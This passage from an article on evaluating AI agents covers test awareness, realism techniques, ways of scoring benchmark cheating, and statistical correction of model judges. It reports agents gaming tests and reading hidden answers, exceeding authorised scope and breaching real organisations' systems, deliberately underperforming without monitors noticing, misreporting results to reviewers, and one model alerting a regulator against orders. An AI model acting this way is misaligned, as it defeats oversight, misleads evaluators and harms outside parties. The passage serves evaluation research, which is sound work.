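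Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 doesn't give the direction or size of awareness's effect on behaviour. Awareness was connected to a choice in 43% of transcripts, but that choice could have been more careful or more careless than usual. OpenAI did one useful check, comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated coding tasks. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour overall, and about 57% fewer on the tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness. The awareness written in the models' reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although unwritten awareness still might.

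### Making the test more realistic

Souly and colleagues distinguish awareness of being tested that is caused by the *environment* from awareness caused by the *task*. In the corner shop, a bank statement that doesn't add up is a flaw in the environment. A message saying that the safe is open and nobody will check it is a suspicious task, even if every detail is realistic. Suspicion caused by the task does less damage to the evaluation if the same tasks occur in real use, because the agent would be equally suspicious there.

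To separate the two, Souly and colleagues had a model summarise the tasks from their own staff's coding sessions and ran those tasks in a simulated environment. The best model could tell the simulated sessions from the real ones only 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Most of the remaining clues for these models came from the task. They were much better at recognising tests that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, and their explanations often mentioned the high stakes.

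In September 2026, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues introduced two techniques intended to make such tests harder to recognise (*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*). They used Petri, a tool in which one model, the auditor, writes the messages and tool replies that the tested model receives.

*Critique refinement* improves each of the auditor's actions before the tested model sees it:

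1. The auditor drafts four versions of its next action.
2. A copy of the tested model explains what makes each draft look like a test, and the auditor rewrites it.
3. The copy compares the old and new versions and keeps the one that looks more like real use. Each draft goes through this cycle twice.
4. The four surviving versions compete in pairs, and the winner becomes part of the test.

*DISH* runs the tested model inside a real coding harness, such as Claude Code, so its instructions and tool descriptions match those in real use. The auditor still writes the tool replies.

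The main measure is the *realism win rate*. The tested model compares a test transcript with a real one, and the rate is the share of pairs in which it ranks the test transcript as more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, the rate would be about 50%.

| Tested model | All tests, standard Petri | With critique refinement | Coding tests, standard Petri | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
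| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

DISH and critique refinement both helped, but the models still recognised most of the tests. With DISH, only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant, and models mentioned being tested about as often as before. With critique refinement, they mentioned it less often.

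These win rates reflect the realism of both the environment and the task, because the tests contain dramatic situations that are rare in ordinary use. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore also started tests with the first message from each of 50 real coding sessions, then compared each result with the original session. Critique refinement raised the win rate by 11 to 26 points, and DISH raised it by 6 to 16 points for three of the four models. But even the better technique left the win rates for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 below 20%. Since both transcripts began with the same request, the simulated environment must still have revealed the test.

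Agents also behaved differently in more realistic tests, but it's hard to say why. Misbehaviour increased in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and decreased in GPT-5.5. In one standard test, GPT-5.5 monitored emissions at a power station where managers were about to submit falsified figures, and it alerted the regulator against orders. In the refined version, no emission limit had been exceeded and the manager was available, so GPT-5.5 raised one authorised alert and left the rest to management. Because the situation had changed, the better behaviour may have nothing to do with awareness of being tested.

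Refinement can also move a test away from its purpose. A rating of how closely the tests of GPT-5.5 followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Realism still improved among the tests that stayed on topic. Models judged all these outcomes, and the researchers checked only the awareness judge against human labels.

Another approach is to start from a real session and simulate only what happens next. OpenAI did this with 54,218 internal coding tasks, replacing the final turn of each. When GPT-5.6 Sol compared Astra's simulated turns with the originals, it judged the simulated turn to be the real one 42.6% of the time. This is close to the 50% expected by chance, but the simulation covers only one turn, so the result can't show how an agent behaves over a simulated month. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) checks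 whether continuing a session makes it less realistic by comparing the original's win rate with its continuation's. Some of the real sessions used for comparison also contain misbehaviour, so misbehaviour alone doesn't identify the test.

### Three ways to count cheating

An agent can also exploit the test, whether or not it behaves differently in real use. METR (2026) found in June that cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon* almost impossible to measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which it succeeds half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In some runs, for example, Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer.

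The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs. Suppose that an agent cheats in a share *c* of its runs and succeeds in a share *p* of the others. Let *q* be the share of the cheating runs in which it would have succeeded if it hadn't been able to cheat. Its success rate without cheating would then be

(1 − *c*)*p* + *cq*.

Nobody observes *q*, so each scoring rule has to assume a value for it. In the table's example, the agent attempts a task ten times, cheats in six runs and honestly solves two of the other four.

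| Treatment of cheating | Assumption about *q* | Success rate in the example | METR's estimate for Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0 | 20% | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the run | Equal to *p* | 50% | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Success | 1 | 80% | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. It normally counts cheating as failure, which is the right rule for measuring how often an agent solves a task honestly when it could cheat. However, this rule probably underestimates what the agent can do, because it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Counting cheating as success assumes that it would have solved all of them.

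Discarding the runs in which an agent cheated is fair only if it would otherwise have done as well in them as in the rest. If the agent cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are the ones that were going well, so its success rate looks too high. If it also takes shortcuts on tasks it finds easy, the bias can go the other way. Discarding also removes a task completely if the agent cheated in every run. METR was left with no data for several informative long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more. The shortage of data on long tasks helps explain an interval that extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

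Evaluators can sometimes estimate *q* by closing the loophole and running the task again. Anthropic did this after finding 11 unintended solutions by a group of Claude Opus 4.6 agents on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. With the leaked information blocked, the agents still solved eight of the 11 problems. The score fell by 0.24 points, whereas marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9. The method works only if evaluators can close the loophole without changing the task.

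Evaluators should choose the rule for scoring cheating before seeing any results, because the choice can determine which model ranks first. METR had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Sol falls below that if cheating counts as failure and far above it if cheating counts as success. Evaluators should also fix the definition of cheating, the detection method and the instructions to the agent in advance, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often agents cheat. Undetected cheating counts as success under all three rules.

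METR concluded that Sol wasn't significantly ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared. This part of the conclusion relies on the developer's own data. OpenAI also had to approve the post, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from the testing firm Gray Swan that range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1% there but about 30% on the benchmark peralice helps run. A low rate on planted shortcuts can also mean that the agent recognised them as bait. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs on peralice's benchmark, yet it exploited unplanted weaknesses in an ordinary coding task.

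### Where the environment ends

OpenAI disclosed that its agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed the same month that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. OpenAI has since introduced stricter isolation and monitors every run in which its Astra models use tools, including their written reasoning. The monitoring alerts staff who can stop a run. New models must also pass alignment tests before OpenAI uses them internally.

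If an agent can reach the internet, the internet is part of its environment, even if the evaluator did not intend it. The test protocol should therefore specify which systems the agent may use, how the evaluator blocks access to the rest, and who can stop the run.

An agent's behaviour in a test also depends on the written instructions. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. No real systems were reachable, and Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly recognised a simulation, the result would be weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. But in earlier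 incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside the limits of their task.

OpenAI also tested agents on very difficult tasks with a planted target outside their authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's system card, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went beyond its scope in 48% of cases, while Astra did so in none. It also notes that the test covered only two planted services, so the results are limited evidence about other situations.

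### Searching trajectories for shortcuts

Evaluators can have a model search long trajectories for shortcuts, then have people confirm what it flags. Automated searches miss some shortcuts, however. When Anthropic improved its search of the BrowseComp runs, it found three more unintended solutions in the results for a single agent and marked them as wrong.

Model judges also raise false alarms. In the study by Souly and colleagues, a model flagged a small share of runs as sabotage of safety research. People reviewed a sample of the flagged runs and found no sabotage. Most of the agents had given reasonable explanations for doing something that wasn't ideal.

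An agent's reasonable explanation can also mislead a human reviewer. When peralice skimmed the runs that a grader had flagged as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations made the grader seem faulty. A closer look showed that Fable 5.2 had misreported numbers in its own code. Human reviewers, like model judges, should therefore check an agent's claims against its files and actions.

Searches that rely on an agent's written reasoning may become less effective. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information. When told to, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without monitors noticing. A search of the agent's actions would catch the deletion of a database, but deliberate underperformance can look like a genuine failure. Most of the models checking Claude come from its own family, according to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*,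 so they may share its errors.

An evaluator can estimate how much cheating goes undetected by running two separate searches and comparing the results. Suppose the first finds 20 runs with confirmed cheating, the second finds 15, and 12 are in both. The second search found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all cheating, its 15 runs imply a total of 25. Together the searches found 23, so about two are missing. This assumes that a run missed by one search is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. Two models may well overlook the same carefully hidden shortcuts, in which case the true total is higher than 25.

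## From verdicts to a score

The simplest score is the share of runs that the judge passed. If the judge makes mistakes, this share will usually differ from the agent's true success rate. But an evaluator who knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the score without knowing which verdicts were wrong.

### Correcting a success rate

A judge passes some runs that succeeded and some that failed. Let θ be the agent's true success rate and *r* the judge's recall, the share of successful runs that it passes. Let *s* be its *specificity*, the share of failed runs that it correctly fails. The judge wrongly passes a share 1 − *s* of the failed runs, so on average it reports a success rate of

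p = θr + (1 − θ)(1 − s).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + s − 1) / (r + s − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

Froger and colleagues compared a plain model judge with Gaia2's checker, and the judge's results show how large the correction can be. Its agreement with human labels was 0.72, its precision 0.53 and its recall 0.83. If precision and recall refer to successes, these three figures also determine the true success rate and the judge's specificity. That assumption fits the researchers' remark that the judge accepted runs too readily.

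1. The judge correctly passes 0.83θ of all runs. These make up 53% of its passes, so it passes 0.83θ / 0.53 = 1.57θ in total.
2. It therefore makes 0.74θ false passes and 0.17θ false fails. Together they must equal the 28% of runs on which it disagrees with people, so θ is 0.28 / 0.91, or about 31%.
3. The judge's reported success rate is 1.57θ, or about 48%.
4. False passes make up about 23% of all runs and failures 69%, so the specificity is 1 − 0.23 / 0.69, or about 0.67.

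With one more decimal place, the formula gives (0.484 + 0.671 − 1) / (0.83 + 0.671 − 1) = 31%. Because the inputs come from the same runs, the formula has to give this result, so the example checks the algebra and not how well the correction works on new runs. The figures are rounded and would fit a true rate anywhere between 30% and 32%.

Under this judge, an agent that always fails would score 33%, and a perfect agent would score 83%. The judge overstates the success rate of any agent whose true rate is below about 66% and understates the rate of better agents. It also halves the differences between agents, because *r* + *s* − 1 is 0.50. If this quantity were zero, the judge would pass failures as often as successes, and no formula could recover the true rate from its verdicts.

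*Balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and specificity, contains the same information. In the phone-assistant study by Wang, Gu and colleagues, it was the best predictor of how close a judge's success rates came to those from human labels.

### When the worse agent comes first

Correcting the score matters most when a judge makes more mistakes about one agent than another. For example, a judge might wrongly pass more of agent A's failures because agent A tends to report success when it has failed.

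| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 40% | 45% |
| Judge's recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Observed success rate | 48% | 43% |
| Corrected with the average specificity, 0.875 | 46% | 40% |
| Corrected with each agent's own specificity | 40% | 45% |

For A, the observed rate is 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 48%. For B, it is 0.45 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.05 = 43%. The judge therefore ranks the worse agent first. Correcting both scores with the same average specificity makes A's false lead slightly larger.

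Lee and colleagues show that error rates measured on easier or harder tasks can be reused in the formula, as long as the judge's recall and specificity stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when these rates differ between the models being judged. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions from an exam-style benchmark. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the judge, Mistral Large, rated it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with shared error rates widened this apparent gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

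The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma than Qwen. Its recall and specificity summed to 1.09 for Gemma's answers, barely above the 1.0 expected from guessing, and 1.38 for Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false lead but left an interval of −64 to +53 points. Biology was a particularly bad case, and the models answered questions rather than acting as agents, but the result still shows that shared error rates can be unsafe.

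Evaluators should therefore measure the judge's error rates separately for each agent. This takes a fair number of labels. With 50 labelled failures per agent, the difference between the two specificities in the table would be about 2.3 standard errors, just enough to detect.

### Many model verdicts, few human ones

Recall and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. Suppose people have labelled *m₁* successes and *m₀* failures, and the judge alone has assessed another *n* runs. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected success rate as approximately

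[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²s(1 − s)/m₀ + θ²r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r + s − 1)².

Collecting more model verdicts reduces only the first term. The other two depend on the human labels. A poor judge makes the divisor small, which increases all three terms.

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) corrects the judge's pass rate without estimating recall and specificity. The evaluator measures how much the judge overstates the success rate on the labelled runs, then subtracts that amount from the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled runs. Suppose people pass 31 of 100 labelled runs and the judge passes 49, so the judge's rate is 18 percentage points too high. If the judge passes 48% of 1,000 other runs, the PPI estimate is 48 − 18 = 30%.

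A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human result and adjusts it by a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's two pass rates:

θ̂ = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the other runs − judge's rate on the labelled runs).

With λ = 0.4, the estimate is 31 + 0.4 × (48 − 49) = 30.6%. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best value depends on how closely those verdicts follow people's.

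Chen, Lu and colleagues derive the variances of these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). The table shows the standard errors, in percentage points, that their formulas give for an agent with a true success rate of 31%. In this example, 1,000 runs have only a model verdict, and another 100 have both a model verdict and a human one.

| Method | Gaia2's model-only judge (recall 0.83, specificity 0.67) | A better judge (0.95 for both) |
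|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts on the 1,000 runs | 1.6, but 17.5 points too high on average | 1.5, but 1.9 points too high on average |
| The 100 human verdicts alone | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Correction formula | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| PPI | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 4.2 | 2.5 |

With the weaker judge, the correction formula gives twice the standard error of the human labels alone, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge than to use this formula. PPI++ improves slightly on the human labels alone, making the 1,000 model verdicts worth about 24 extra human labels. With the better judge, they are worth about 250. The raw verdicts look the most precise because their standard error doesn't include the bias.

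Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that with large samples, PPI always has a smaller variance than the correction formula. But PPI needs labelled runs that resemble the unlabelled ones. The Gaia2 judge overstates an agent's success rate by 17.5 points if the true rate is 31%, but hardly at all if it is 66%. If people label only runs on easy tasks, PPI will subtract too little from the score on hard tasks. The safest choice is to label a random sample of each agent's runs on the tasks in the evaluation. If people use earlier verdicts to choose which runs to label, they need special versions of PPI, such as the one in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

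PPI also doesn't make up for a very poor judge. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points. The true difference was 4.8 points, which fell outside the confidence interval.

Judge scores need the correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which statistical tests on raw judge scores often found differences that didn't exist. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, these false positives were most common when agreement was almost perfect. Collecting more verdicts doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces random error but leaves bias unchanged. If a judge favours one of two equally good agents by two points, the difference will look statistically significant once each agent has 10,000 runs.

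Arawjo suggests using a judge only if the squared correlation between its scores and people's scores is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The Gaia2 judge's figures imply a squared correlation of about 0.21. Arawjo's software does not calculate any statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

### Success once in k attempts, or every time

Even with a perfect judge, an agent may succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. Evaluators describe this variation with two measures. *pass@k* is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, and *pass^k* is the chance of succeeding in all *k*. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, *pass@k* is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ and *pass^k* is qᵏ.

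Two agents with the same average can differ greatly on both measures. In this example, agent A has a 50% chance of succeeding on each task, while agent B always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the other half.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in five | 97% | 50% |
| Success in all five | 3% | 50% |

The evaluator therefore has to calculate both measures for each task before averaging over tasks. pass@k is useful when someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, as with software that has reliable tests. For an agent that runs a shop unattended, pass^k is more relevant, because customers experience every attempt.

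With *N* runs of a task and *C* successes, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) estimates pass@k by considering every possible group of *k* runs:

pass@k = 1 − (groups of k failures) / (all groups of k runs).

If an agent succeeds in 4 of 10 runs, there are 120 possible groups of three runs, and 20 of them contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 20/120, or 83%. Four groups contain only successes, so pass^3 is 4/120, or 3.3%. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) instead raises the observed success rate to the power *k*, which gives 0.4³, or 6.4%. This shortcut overestimates pass^*k* on average, especially with few runs.

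Judge errors can distort both measures badly. Suppose the Gaia2 judge errs independently in each run. An agent that always fails would then appear to succeed at least once in five attempts 86% of the time, because the judge has five chances to pass a failure. An agent that always succeeds would appear to succeed in all five attempts only 39% of the time. The distortion is smaller if the judge tends to repeat its errors on a task, but pass@k from an uncorrected judge is still weak evidence that an agent can do the task.

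### How many tasks, how many runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much a score depends on luck. They collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used for each task. A reported improvement of two or three points could therefore be due to chance.

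Repeating runs reduces this variation, but runs of the same task are not independent evidence about other tasks. Let *B* be the variance of true success rates between tasks, and *W* the average variance between runs of the same task. With *T* tasks and *K* runs of each, the variance of the average score is

B/T + W/(TK).

If *B* is 0.15 and *W* is 0.10, fifty tasks with one run each give a standard error of 7.1 points. Running each task ten times reduces it only to 5.7, while using the same 500 runs on 500 different tasks would reduce it to 2.2. Adding tasks therefore helps more than repeating runs when the goal is to predict success on new tasks. If only those fifty tasks matter, *B* no longer contributes to the error, and ten runs of each give a standard error of 1.4 points.

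Published error margins don't always make this distinction. Froger and colleagues ran each of 160 Gaia2 scenarios for carrying out instructions three times, and report 69.2% ± 2.1 for GPT-5 (high). That margin matches the standard error for 480 independent runs. If every scenario had the same result in all three runs, the standard error for a claim about new scenarios of the same kind would be 3.6 points, so the appropriate figure lies between 2.1 and 3.6.

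A stable average can also hide unstable results on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, tested the same agent five times. Its average score was 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. But of the 32 combinations of a scenario and a simulated user, the agent passed a formal check of the result in all five runs for 15, in some runs for 16, and in none for one.

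### Finding the source of the variation

The agent, the random events, the simulated user and the judge all contribute to the variation between runs. An evaluator can separate much of this variation by repeating one part at a time. Suppose a model judge scores each month in the corner shop out of 100.

1. The evaluator has the judge grade the same run several times. The scores have a variance of 16, which comes from the judge.
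2. The evaluator then repeats the run with the same seed and grades each new run once. The variance is 116, so about 100 comes from the agent and the simulated customers.
3. Finally, the evaluator repeats the run with new seeds. The variance is 256, so about 140 comes from the events.

Grading every run three times would reduce the variance from 256 to 245. Running three separate months with new seeds, grading each once and averaging the scores would reduce it to 85, so money is better spent on more runs than on more grading. In *AgentLens*, too, 60.5% of the variance came from whether the agent passed the formal check, not from the judge's scores.

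The agent and the customers are hard to separate because each responds to the other. Replacing the customers with a fixed script in some runs would give a rough estimate of their contribution. The subtractions above also assume that the sources are independent, which is only roughly true. A heatwave, for example, may do more harm to an agent that has already made mistakes.

None of these repetitions reveals bias, because a judge or umpire that is always equally generous adds nothing to the variance.

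Some runs fail because a server crashes or an account runs out of credit. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* excludes these runs so that infrastructure failures don't affect the agent's score. But an agent can also cause a crash, for example by filling the disk, so the evaluator should apply the same rule to every agent and report how many runs it excludes.

### One model, two harnesses

A score depends on the harness and the budget as well as the model. For example, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's own test, a set of unfamiliar games that an agent has to figure out without instructions.

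In the *Standard* harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter* also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. Both functions are features of OpenAI's service. The table shows the scores at each reasoning setting and the total costs, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
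|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is almost as large when both use the maximum. The games have fixed rules and goals, so disagreements about what counts as success can't explain the gap. The harness adds 36 points at the maximum setting and 80 at the low one, so an evaluator can't convert a score from one harness to the other by subtracting a fixed amount.

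ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter harness shows what Astra can do with the features its developer designed for it, which is more useful to a customer who would have those features. ARC Prize now plans to report both.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect of preserving reasoning and compressing conversations on Sol's scores.

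A new harness can also help one model and hurt another. When Froger and colleagues let agents make several tool calls at once, GPT-5 (minimal)'s score for carrying out instructions rose from 31.9% to 34.9%, but Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 13.8% to 7.5%. The ranking of the models they tested stayed the same, but it might have changed if the scores had been closer.

### What to report

Arawjo notes that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. Fiedler offers a checklist for the judge's part of an evaluation. For an open-ended agent evaluation, a report should also describe the agent and its environment. It should state:

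1. what the score measures, and whether it uses raw or corrected verdicts;
2. the exact model, harness, reasoning setting and budget, with the average cost of a run;
3. the version of the environment, how it generates events, and whether the agents faced the same seeds;
4. which models and prompts served as simulated user, umpire and judge, and which of them share a family with a tested agent;
5. the judge's true and false passes and fails against human labels, separately for each agent, with who did the labelling and how the evaluator chose the runs;
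6. the raw and corrected success rates side by side, with the method of correction;
7. the number of tasks, the number of runs of each, and the results for every task, so that readers can calculate pass@k and pass^k themselves;
8. an interval for each score and each difference between agents, with the sources of uncertainty it covers, such as the choice of tasks, the repeated runs and the human labels;
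9. how many runs the evaluator excluded for each agent and why, and how the score treats cheating and runs the judge couldn't decide;
10. every occasion on which a person helped an agent;
11. which agents are too close to rank, and which conclusions the evaluator has weakened because the judge performed poorly.
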